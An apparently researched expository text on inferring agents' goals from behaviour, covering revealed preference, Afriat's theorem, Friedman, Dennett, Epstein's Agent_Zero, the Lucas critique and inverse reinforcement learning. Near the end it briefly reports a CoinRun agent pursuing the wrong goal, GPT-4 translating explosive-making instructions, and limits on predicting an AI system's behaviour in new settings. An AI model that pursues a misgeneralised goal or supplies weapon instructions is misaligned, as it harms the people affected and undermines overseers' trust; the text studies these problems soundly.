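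Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function that rises with every good must satisfy the axiom. Sydney Afriat proved the more surprising converse in 1967. If a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies the axiom, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains all of it. (Concave means, roughly, that additional amounts never add more utility than earlier ones did.)

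The function can be built directly from the data. For each purchase, find a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, such that every pair of purchases satisfies

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

The utility of any basket *x* is then the smallest of the values *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ). Suppose the woman had instead bought 3 teas and 1 coffee on Monday, and 1 tea and 3 coffees on Friday. Each basket would have cost $7 on the other day, so there is no contradiction. Setting both utility levels to 5 and both values of λ to 1 gives

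*U* = min(tea + 2 × coffee, 2 × tea + coffee).

She gets a utility of 5 on both days, and nothing else she could afford would give her more.

Afriat's theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that it is unique. The function tea^0.37 + coffee^0.37 also explains the same purchases. If tea later cost $1 and coffee $3, she would buy no coffee under the first function, and about one coffee for every 5.7 teas under the second.

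### What passing and failing the test mean

Passing the test is weak evidence that someone has a utility function. At the prices in the table, a shopper who divided the $5 at random would violate the axiom only by spending at least two-thirds of the money on the more expensive drink both days. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. If prices stay the same and only income changes, anyone who spends all the money passes. A useful test needs many purchases at prices that vary a lot.

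Failing is not decisive either. Dziewulski and colleagues report that real purchases very commonly violate the axiom, so economists also measure how badly. To calculate Afriat's *efficiency index*, they count a basket as strictly worse than the chosen one only if it would have cost less than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which all contradictions disappear. For the woman in the table it is 0.8, because each rejected basket would have cost 80 per cent of her spending. We can describe her as a utility maximiser who is careless with up to a fifth of her money, though such a description stops being worthwhile if the index is low enough.

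### Utility as a useful description

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that it does not matter whether people actually calculate their utility or profits, because we should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. In his example, an expert billiard player makes shots *as if* working out the angles with complicated formulas, because anyone who couldn't get much the same results would not be an expert. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, because those that fall far short tend to go out of business. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, calls it the most cited and most controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century economics.

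Friedman's best example is the leaves on a tree, which have no minds. They are placed roughly as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed and could move at once to any free position. In reality, leaves just grow better where there is more light. But the made-up goal is much shorter than a list of rules for trees in open fields, on northern slopes and beside walls.

Friedman also insisted that anyone proposing a hypothesis must specify where it works. The usual formula for falling bodies is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. The hypothesis that leaves are arranged as if they sought sunlight has limits too. If someone builds a wall that shades one side of a full-grown tree, leaves that could move would be on the sunny side within minutes, but real leaves stay where they are and the tree takes seasons to change shape.

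The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Friedman and makes successful prediction the criterion for having beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

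We could attribute beliefs and desires to any object, but Dennett argues that we gain nothing by doing so for a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that it would stay put and chose its desires to match.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of a gain more precise. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. For the woman who takes an umbrella when it is cloudy, recording each morning of a year separately takes 365 binary digits. If we already have the weather record and she broke her usual pattern on 10 days, listing those days takes about 63 digits, plus a few more to state the pattern and the number of exceptions.

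But the rule "takes the umbrella when it is cloudy" shortens the record as well as any goal could. The goal "dislikes getting wet" is worth adding only if it also covers other behaviour, such as when she wears boots, waits for a bus or brings in the washing, because it can then replace many rules. On this view, having a goal is a matter of degree, and the evidence for a goal is the range of behaviour it covers.

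Dennett accepts that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both can make money betting on what comes next. In *True Believers*, he also accepts that two interpretations of a person may work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them, but he considers radically different interpretations a negligible problem in practice.

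The earlier example of Home and Work is a reason to doubt this. The original and shaped rewards describe very different men but make identical predictions until switching becomes unreliable. Dennett can exclude many strange rewards by starting, as *True Believers* recommends, from the desires a creature ought to have, such as desires for food, comfort and the absence of pain. That is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

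### Epstein's objections

*Inverse Generative Social Science* rejects Friedman's defence. Falling rocks conform to Newton's equations without solving them, but Epstein argues that people often don't conform to the equations of rational choice. In one early experiment, two RAND Corporation researchers played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, knowing when it would end. Players who care only about their own payoffs, and can count on each other to reason the same way, should defect in the last game, therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Instead, one researcher cooperated in 68 of the games and the other in 78.

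This is good evidence against those assumptions taken together, but weak evidence against utility maximisation by itself. A selfish player who expects others to return cooperation for a while may do best by cooperating until near the end of the game.

Epstein's second objection is stronger. People can also reach the best outcome by copying others or by trying things at random, so if they behave "as if" rational, they equally behave "as if" imitating. The simulated workers who mostly copied their friends, for example, still ended up retiring at the earliest age. In such a case, calling people rational doesn't explain how they decide. Friedman could accept this, since the hypothesis was only about results. But recovering a goal, or predicting how quickly people will respond to a new retirement age, requires knowing more than the result.

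Epstein compares the mistake to trying to learn how people sing by studying a perfect recording of a soprano. Listeners behind a screen could not tell the recording from the soprano, but studying it would not teach them how people produce sound. They could soon tell the two apart by asking for a different song.

The selection argument is also weaker for people than for firms, because a firm that keeps losing money will close, but a person who buys the wrong drinks will survive. Epstein points out that the argument is especially awkward for economists who describe addiction as rational, because addiction makes people more likely to die.

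### Can utility maximisation be wrong?

Epstein also objects that if every possible choice maximises some acceptable utility function, the claim that people maximise utility cannot be falsified. This is correct if the function is unrestricted, because someone who is indifferent between all options could choose any of them, as with the constant reward discussed earlier.

Afriat's theorem shows that modest restrictions are enough to make the claim testable. The woman's purchases refute the hypothesis that she has a fixed utility function and always prefers more to less. Under stronger restrictions, even a single choice can be informative. In an example equivalent to one from Dziewulski and colleagues, a man pays $2 for a ticket that wins a prize if a fair coin lands heads, when the same money would have bought two tickets that each win that prize on tails. Some increasing utility function explains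 his choice, because a single purchase cannot violate the axiom. But his choice rules out any utility function that depends only on the size of the winnings and their probability, and rises with the winnings.

Defenders of utility maximisation can save it from any such refutation by relaxing a restriction. The woman's tastes may have changed between Monday and Friday, or Monday's drinks may have affected what she wanted later. *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing* (Day, 1986) argues that if preferences can depend on experience, even cyclic and chaotic sequences of choices are compatible with optimal behaviour. Epstein acknowledges that calling rational choice theory either unfalsifiable or already falsified is a strong claim, and settles for the milder claim that the theory does not apply convincingly everywhere and is less unified than some believe. The milder claim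 is easier to defend because many versions of the theory lie between those extremes, and each has to be tested separately.

### Arrow's creature of habit

*Inverse Generative Social Science* quotes an example that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed to show that a theory of choice could do without utility maximisation. In the example, a shopper acts out of habit. When prices or income change, the shopper picks the basket that fits the new budget and differs least from the previous one.

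This rule can produce exactly the purchases in the table above. Suppose the price of coffee jumped on Wednesday. We measure change as the straight-line distance between two baskets on a graph of tea against coffee, and assume that the woman always spends $5 and can buy part of a cup.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Closest basket to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees |
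| Wednesday | $1 | $9.90 | 0.84 teas, 0.42 coffees |
| Friday | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee |

On Wednesday she cut back mostly on coffee, and on Friday she built up again from the little she had. She followed a single rule throughout, but someone who tried to infer her preferences from her behaviour would find a contradiction.

Arrow pointed out that such a shopper does not return to her original basket when prices return to their original level. Suppose she has $10, tea and coffee cost $1 each, and she buys 5 of each. If tea rises to $2, she buys 3 teas and 4 coffees, the closest basket she can afford. When tea falls back to $1, she buys 4.5 teas and 5.5 coffees. Each time tea rises to $2 and falls back again, she ends up buying a tenth less tea than before. A shopper with a fixed utility function and a single best basket at each set of prices would go back to 5 of each every time.

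These purchases pass the revealed preference test because they can be explained by a utility function that assigns the same value to both baskets she buys at equal prices. So the same habit can pass or fail the test depending on the history of prices.

Arrow considered the habit theory more powerful than the standard one and at least as testable. It predicts an exact basket from a single earlier purchase, but only once we decide how to measure change. Counting tea in pots instead of cups would alter the distances between baskets and therefore the predictions.

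One can also describe Arrow's shopper as having a utility function that depends on yesterday's basket and falls with every departure from it. When she shops daily at prices she didn't expect, saying that she changes as little as possible and saying that she wants to change as little as possible predict the same purchases. The predictions differ if we announce on Monday that coffee will cost $9.90 on Wednesday. A shopper who wanted to avoid disruption and planned ahead would buy some coffee early, while one who merely followed Arrow's rule wouldn't change her purchases until Wednesday.

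Economists often take this middle course and put habits inside the utility function. Auer (2026) analysed households' cereal purchases, treating each cereal as a combination of attributes such as sugar. The purchases were more consistent with the model when it allowed for habit formation. This is evidence that past consumption matters, but it doesn't show whether the households planned around their habits or just repeated past purchases.

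### Acting on fear without a reason

Emotions can make behaviour depend even less on goals than habits do. Agent_Zero, a simulated agent that Epstein introduced in 2013, has a level of fear that grows when it experiences attacks and fades when they stop. It also estimates the threat as the average share of attackers among the people it has recently seen. The agent adds its fear to this estimate, then adds a weighted sum of the same totals for the other agents in its network, and acts if the result exceeds a threshold.

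*Inverse Generative Social Science* describes a run in which three such agents occupy a territory. Some inhabitants of the north-east ambush the two agents there, which respond by destroying everything within a certain radius. The attacks decline and the estimated threat falls to zero, but the two agents keep destroying places from which no attack has come.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose an agent on its own acts whenever fear plus the estimate exceeds 0.3. Fear is 0.8 when the attacks stop and loses 5 per cent of its value each day, while the estimate covers the last 10 days. After 10 quiet days the estimate is zero, but fear is still 0.48. The agent keeps acting until the twentieth day, when fear drops below 0.3.

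Epstein argues that further destruction cannot make the agent any safer, because the agent itself estimates the threat at zero. He is answering defenders of rational choice, who might say that the agent sees some benefit in carrying on. If destruction has any downside, an agent that cared only about safety would stop.

Epstein's colleague Erez Hatna suggested another goal, that Agent_Zero acts to reduce its own disposition to act. This explains its behaviour well during the attacks, when destroying attackers lowers the estimate and eventually the fear. It fits poorly afterwards, because destroying peaceful villages doesn't make the fear fade any faster. We could invent a reward for destroying things while afraid, but that would only restate the rule.

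The third agent is stationed in the peaceful south-west, where nobody ever attacks it. Its companions' dispositions can still push it over the threshold, and it then destroys the village around it. In one run it acts before the other two, so it cannot be imitating them. An observer who saw only this agent might infer that it hated the villagers.

Agent_Zero is a simulation, so it can show only that such behaviour is possible without a matching goal. For evidence about people, Epstein cites a 1975 experiment by Zillmann and colleagues. Learning of mitigating circumstances made moderately aroused people retaliate less, but had little effect on extremely aroused people. The result fits the idea that strong emotion can override what people know, but the experiment does not test Agent_Zero's equations.

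How to stop the violence depends on why the agents commit it. If the agents in the north-east were rational but misinformed about the threat, accurate information would stop them. But Agent_Zero already estimates the threat accurately, so only time or calmer companions would help. Cutting the third agent's links to the others would stop it at once, whereas an agent that hated the villagers would continue even without those links.

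### When a habit and a goal come apart

In other cases the choice between a goal and a rule makes no practical difference. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that it switches the boiler on below 20 degrees. Both descriptions give the same predictions while the boiler works. If the boiler runs out of fuel, something that wanted a warm room would try another way to heat it, but an ordinary thermostat can only leave the switch on.

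Dennett imagines improving the thermostat step by step, so that it learns to recognise shivering people, buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. A full list of its rules would now be long, but "it wants the room to be warm" summarises most of them and helps predict what it will do when something new goes wrong. There is a better case for saying that this thermostat has a goal than that the ordinary one does, even if engineers built it entirely out of rules.

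People's behaviour probably falls between following a single habit and maximising a utility function that covers everything they do. Suppes (2003), in *Rationality, habits and freedom*, argues that deliberation enters rational choice mainly through constraints that people put into practice as habits. The woman with the umbrella may have thought about rain once, years ago, and followed the same rule ever since. Suppose a soaking would lower her utility by 5 units, and she moves to a town where rain follows only 10 per cent of cloudy mornings. Carrying the umbrella still lowers her utility by 1 unit, but it now saves her only 0.5 on average. If she leaves it at home as soon as she learns the odds, she is acting directly on her goal. If she carries it for a month and then stops, she was following a habit at first and may have changed it to serve her goal. If she still carries it after ten years,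 the rule "if cloudy, take the umbrella" describes her behaviour better than a utility function does.

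## Testing a recovered goal under changed conditions

Two goals can predict the same behaviour until conditions change. Suppose that 60 of a harbour's 100 fishing boats usually go to a northern ground and 40 to a southern one. The northern ground yields 6 tonnes of fish a day and the southern one 4, and the boats at each ground share its fish equally. If every skipper wants the largest catch, the boats will settle at 60 and 40, where each lands 100 kilograms a day and nobody gains by switching. But the northern ground also covers 30 square kilometres and the southern one 20. If every skipper instead wants as much room as possible, the boats will settle at the same split, with two boats to each square kilometre.

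### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Fit to the original data is the weakest test of a goal, because researchers chose the goal because it fit that data. If they try thousands of candidates, some will fit by luck. Each test in the table can expose a mistake that the tests above it may miss.

| Test | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Fit to the original data | The goal cannot produce the observed behaviour |
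| Reserved data of the same kind | The goal fits chance features of the original sample |
| A new population | The goal describes the original agents but not others like them |
| A new environment | Two circumstances always went together, and the goal involves the wrong one |
| A deliberate intervention | Something else changed along with the environment |

Reserved data are observations that researchers set aside before fitting, as Vu and colleagues could have done with the later years of their drinking survey. Both goals for the skippers would fit the data from any number of reserved days, and from another harbour where larger grounds hold proportionally more fish.

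A season in which the fish move south but the amount of room stays the same would distinguish the goal of finding fish from the goal of finding room. But if a storm drove the fish south, skippers who follow them may only be avoiding the waves. If researchers toss a coin to decide where to release young fish, they can be confident that the weather did not determine the release site.

The ranking is only a rough guide. Even an intervention is useless if every remaining goal predicts the same response to it.

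### Why habits can fail when policy changes

The *Lucas critique*, from *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976), is the argument that a model can forecast the economy well and still be useless for judging a new policy. Such models consist of estimated rules for how people spend, invest and set prices. People adopted those rules to suit existing conditions and may adopt different ones when a policy changes the conditions, which gives economists a practical reason to want to know the goals behind the rules.

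One of Lucas's examples is a consumer who spends a fixed share of *permanent income*, roughly the steady income she can expect in the long run. She estimates it from her past incomes, giving recent years the most weight. An economist who watches her long enough will find a stable rule that predicts her spending from her current and past incomes.

Now suppose the government announces that it will pay her an extra $100 a year for ever. If she spends 90 per cent of her permanent income, her spending rises by $90 at once. The economist's rule counts only part of the first payment as permanent income. If it gives a weight of 43 per cent to the current year's income, 23 per cent to the previous year's and 14 per cent to the year before that, it predicts that her spending will be $39 higher in the first year, $59 higher in the second and $72 higher in the third. This error eventually fades, but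 Lucas shows that it may never fade if the payment grows steadily.

A tax credit for firms that buy machines is another example. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and the firm's capital costs it 14 per cent a year. Ignoring other taxes, owning the machine for a year costs $29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the price of machines now and in the future, so the yearly cost falls to $26.10. But if the credit will end next year, the firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 a year later. The cost of owning it for the year is 1.14 × 90 − 85 = $17.60.

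Firms also have a reason to wait in years without the credit, because it may return. Lucas calculates that if a credit typically lasts for one year and then disappears for five, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect that economists would predict by treating it as permanent. The firms want profit in both cases, but they have different expectations about the credit. Lucas accepts that there may be no reliable way to forecast a policy's effects when policymakers deliberately mislead people about what to expect.

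The critique also applies to agent-based models with fixed rules. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) uses a simulated epidemic to show that a policymaker who ignores changes in people's decision rules can choose very costly lockdown policies. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that agents run by language models are less vulnerable because they can reason about a change instead of following hard-coded rules. However, they may not adapt as real people would.

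Replacing rules with goals does not guarantee a stable model either. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) objects that even a model of optimizing households can contain estimated numbers that mix the households' circumstances with their responses to those circumstances. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) adds that people may change their behavioural rules for reasons unrelated to expectations. Modellers therefore need to test whether a recovered goal still holds after a change in policy.

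### Forecasting the result of an experiment

A randomized trial can test whether a recovered goal predicts behaviour under changed conditions. Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe an early test, published by Wise in 1985, that used an experiment in which some families received a rent subsidy. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from the families who did not receive it, used the model to forecast the subsidy's effect on the others, and compared the forecast with what happened.

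Few researchers followed this example until Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), which studied a programme that paid parents if their children attended school. The paper estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from before the programme began. The model's predictions tracked the experimental results.

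Researchers could predict the effect of a new subsidy because children's wages already varied between villages. *Education Choices in Mexico* explains that the programme changed the price of schooling relative to child labour. If a child could earn 200 pesos a month and the subsidy is 50, going to school costs the family 150 pesos, the same as in an unsubsidized village where the child could earn 150. This reasoning assumes parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, and that being slightly richer doesn't otherwise affect their choice.

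A successful forecast is much better evidence than a good fit, because the researchers could not adjust the model to the result. But any other goal that implies the same response to the price of schooling would pass this test too. In *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, Attanasio (2018) uses cases from Mexico, India and Kenya to describe how economists combine trials with such models to evaluate untried policies.

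### Guaranteeing an outcome in advance

An intervention can also show what an agent is trying to achieve. If Alice waters her plants to make them grow, she should stop once she knows they will grow anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. In its simplest form, an agent that chooses action *a* intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action *a*′ would make *a*′ at least as good:

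*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′, with the outcome guaranteed).

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the garage is worth $20,000 to him and the insurance pays $50,000, so he gains $30,000 from the fire. If the insurer would pay anyway, he would gain $50,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he would not light the fire. This shows that he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he would still light the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

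People often have several reasons for an action. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 units to her and the donation costs 6, so donating leaves her 6 units better off. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, not donating would be worth only 4 units and she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, not donating would be worth 8 and she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed without the action, would make the alternative at least as good. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so each benefit belongs to at least one and Alice intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it never belongs to a smallest set.

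Outcomes that an agent brings about as a means to its goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would not collect them if it were guaranteed to have them. An observer can test whether the beans are its final goal by guaranteeing the coffee instead and checking whether the robot still collects beans.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that does not require the observer to know the utility function. The observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains.

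Researchers have applied this test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally finds a coin at the right-hand end of each level. One program still ran to the end when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it.

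We can use the test to find which outcome an agent's behaviour depends on, but not whether the agent has a utility function. A household in Schelling's model stops moving once it has enough neighbours like itself, even if it is only following a rule. An agent can also keep behaving the same way out of habit or emotion, as Agent_Zero did after the attacks had stopped.

The intervention must also leave the agent's beliefs and goals unchanged. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Naming the explosive may have helped GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive application of the test would ignore these possible changes and conclude that GPT-4 had intended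 to teach the user to make explosives.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal, the agent's beliefs about cause and effect can make its next choice impossible to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still infer. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a *world model*, a set of causal mechanisms that it uses to predict the results of its decisions.
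- It is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer has watched it.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The observer can see how much utility each decision produced.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to maximise the number of patients who recover. Doctors then start giving every patient another drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the original patients already had. The table shows two world models that fit the original data exactly.

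| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 40% | 60% |
| With the extra drug, according to one world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the extra drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has the first world model and A if it has the second. An observer who has seen only the original patients cannot tell which model it has.

We can also calculate the range of recovery rates the system might expect. Among the 40 per cent of patients who already had this blood pressure, everyone recovered with B and half recovered with A. The data do not show how the extra drug would affect the other 60 per cent, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. The system could therefore expect 40 to 100 per cent of all patients to recover with B, and 20 to 80 per cent with A. B's expected advantage over A lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

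To rule out a decision, the observer must show that some alternative is better even when the alternative does as badly as the data allow and the decision does as well as they allow. Put utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the share of the original cases that already met the new condition under a given decision, and *u* the average utility in those cases. If the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out A exactly when

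*p*B *u*B > *p*A *u*A + 1 − *p*A.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. If 80 per cent of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose A.

Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if the observer knows that the causes of blood pressure will change but not how. Relaxing the assumptions also widens the range. When the system's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −55 points in one calculation. It falls to −64 points if the system has its own idea of recovery that is guaranteed to match the observer's in only 90 per cent of the cases the observer counts as recoveries. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas are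 related, the observer can infer nothing about the system's preference from the data.

An AI system's good record in one setting therefore does not by itself guarantee safe behaviour in another, even if the system is competent and its goal is known. Watching the system in several settings can narrow the range, as can knowing something about its causal model. But the limits are worst cases, since they allow for any world model that fits the data, however implausible. They also give no probabilities. An observer who makes further assumptions could predict more, but might be wrong.

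### Choosing the next environment

Theorems on inverse reinforcement learning show that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments is often enough to determine its reward function, but the observer still has to choose the environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method for cases where the environment is easy to change but observations of the agent are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction of an object but needs a skilled person for every demonstration.

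The method assumes a noisily rational agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first uses observations of the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly chooses the environment with the largest estimated information gain for the next observation. The estimated gain is high when the agent's behaviour in an environment is sensitive to weights that are still uncertain.

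Suppose we have 100 units of information about how much a driver values saving time but only 2 about how much the driver values safety. Watching another trip on a dry road would add 20 units about time and none about safety, while watching one on an icy road would add 5 about time and 1 about safety. The method selects the icy road, even though it adds less information in total, because it increases our information about safety by half, whereas the dry road increases our information about time by only a fifth.

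Villin and colleagues measure error by how much reward the agent would lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the first phase, the guaranteed limit on this loss in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observed action sequences. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the first phase but does not slow the later improvement. In a completely new environment, some error may remain however many sequences are observed. For example, an observer who only sees trips on dry roads cannot learn how much the driver dislikes skidding.

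In one experiment, a simulated agent moved through mazes with rewards at three locations, and the method could choose among 100 mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 observed journeys as trying each maze in turn did after 100. The version with the first phase, which is the only one with the mathematical guarantee, caught up after about 60 journeys.

The method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any reward. In an open maze of this kind, a noisily rational agent wanders at random, which shows that it values all reachable squares equally. But choosing environments carefully made little difference in another experiment, where every environment revealed the same information about the reward.

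The simulated agents in these experiments fitted the method's assumptions. Villin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if a real agent slightly misunderstands its task, or is more or less noisy than the observer assumes, but with an extra error term that more data cannot remove. For a wrong noise level, the upper limit on this term grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as high for a 20 per cent mistake as for a 10 per cent one.

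But even this result holds only if a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the agent's behaviour in every environment. Someone who follows habits or gives in to nearby temptations may seem to have different rewards in different environments. The theory also relies on noisy choices, so it does not cover perfectly rational agents.

### Separating two goals in a simulation

Researchers can apply the same idea to an agent-based model, even if it has no formula for information gain:

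1. Keep every goal that fits the existing data, along with the range of weights that the data allow.
2. List the changes in conditions that they could create or wait for.
3. Simulate each goal many times under each change.
4. Find the change for which the predictions differ most, compared with how much they vary from run to run.
5. Write down the predictions, then observe the real agents under that change.
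6. Drop the goals that fail, and repeat if more than one is left.

The candidate goals for the fishing boats are to catch as much as possible and to have as much room as possible. The table shows how many boats would go north under each goal once the fleet has adjusted.

| Change | Boats in the north if skippers want fish | Boats in the north if skippers want room | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
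| The fleet doubles to 200 boats | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Both grounds lose half their fish | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Half the northern ground closes, along with half its fish | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| The northern catch falls from 6 tonnes to 4 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| The southern catch rises from 4 tonnes to 9 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The best test is to increase the southern catch, for example by releasing young fish there and waiting for them to grow. Closing half the northern ground would move 17 boats but would not help identify the goal.

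Suppose the number of boats in the north follows a normal distribution around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 5. If the researchers increased the southern catch, a count of 42 boats in the north on one day would be about 600 times as probable for skippers who want fish as for skippers who want room. Reducing the northern catch to 4 tonnes instead would give much weaker evidence. A count of 52, again two boats above the prediction for skippers who want fish, would be only about three times as probable for them as for skippers who want room.

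The result could also count against both goals. If 50 boats went north day after day after the southern catch rose, each prediction would be wrong by 10 boats. Skippers who care about both fish and room might behave this way, but the researchers would have thought of that goal only after seeing the result, so they would need to test it by changing the conditions again.
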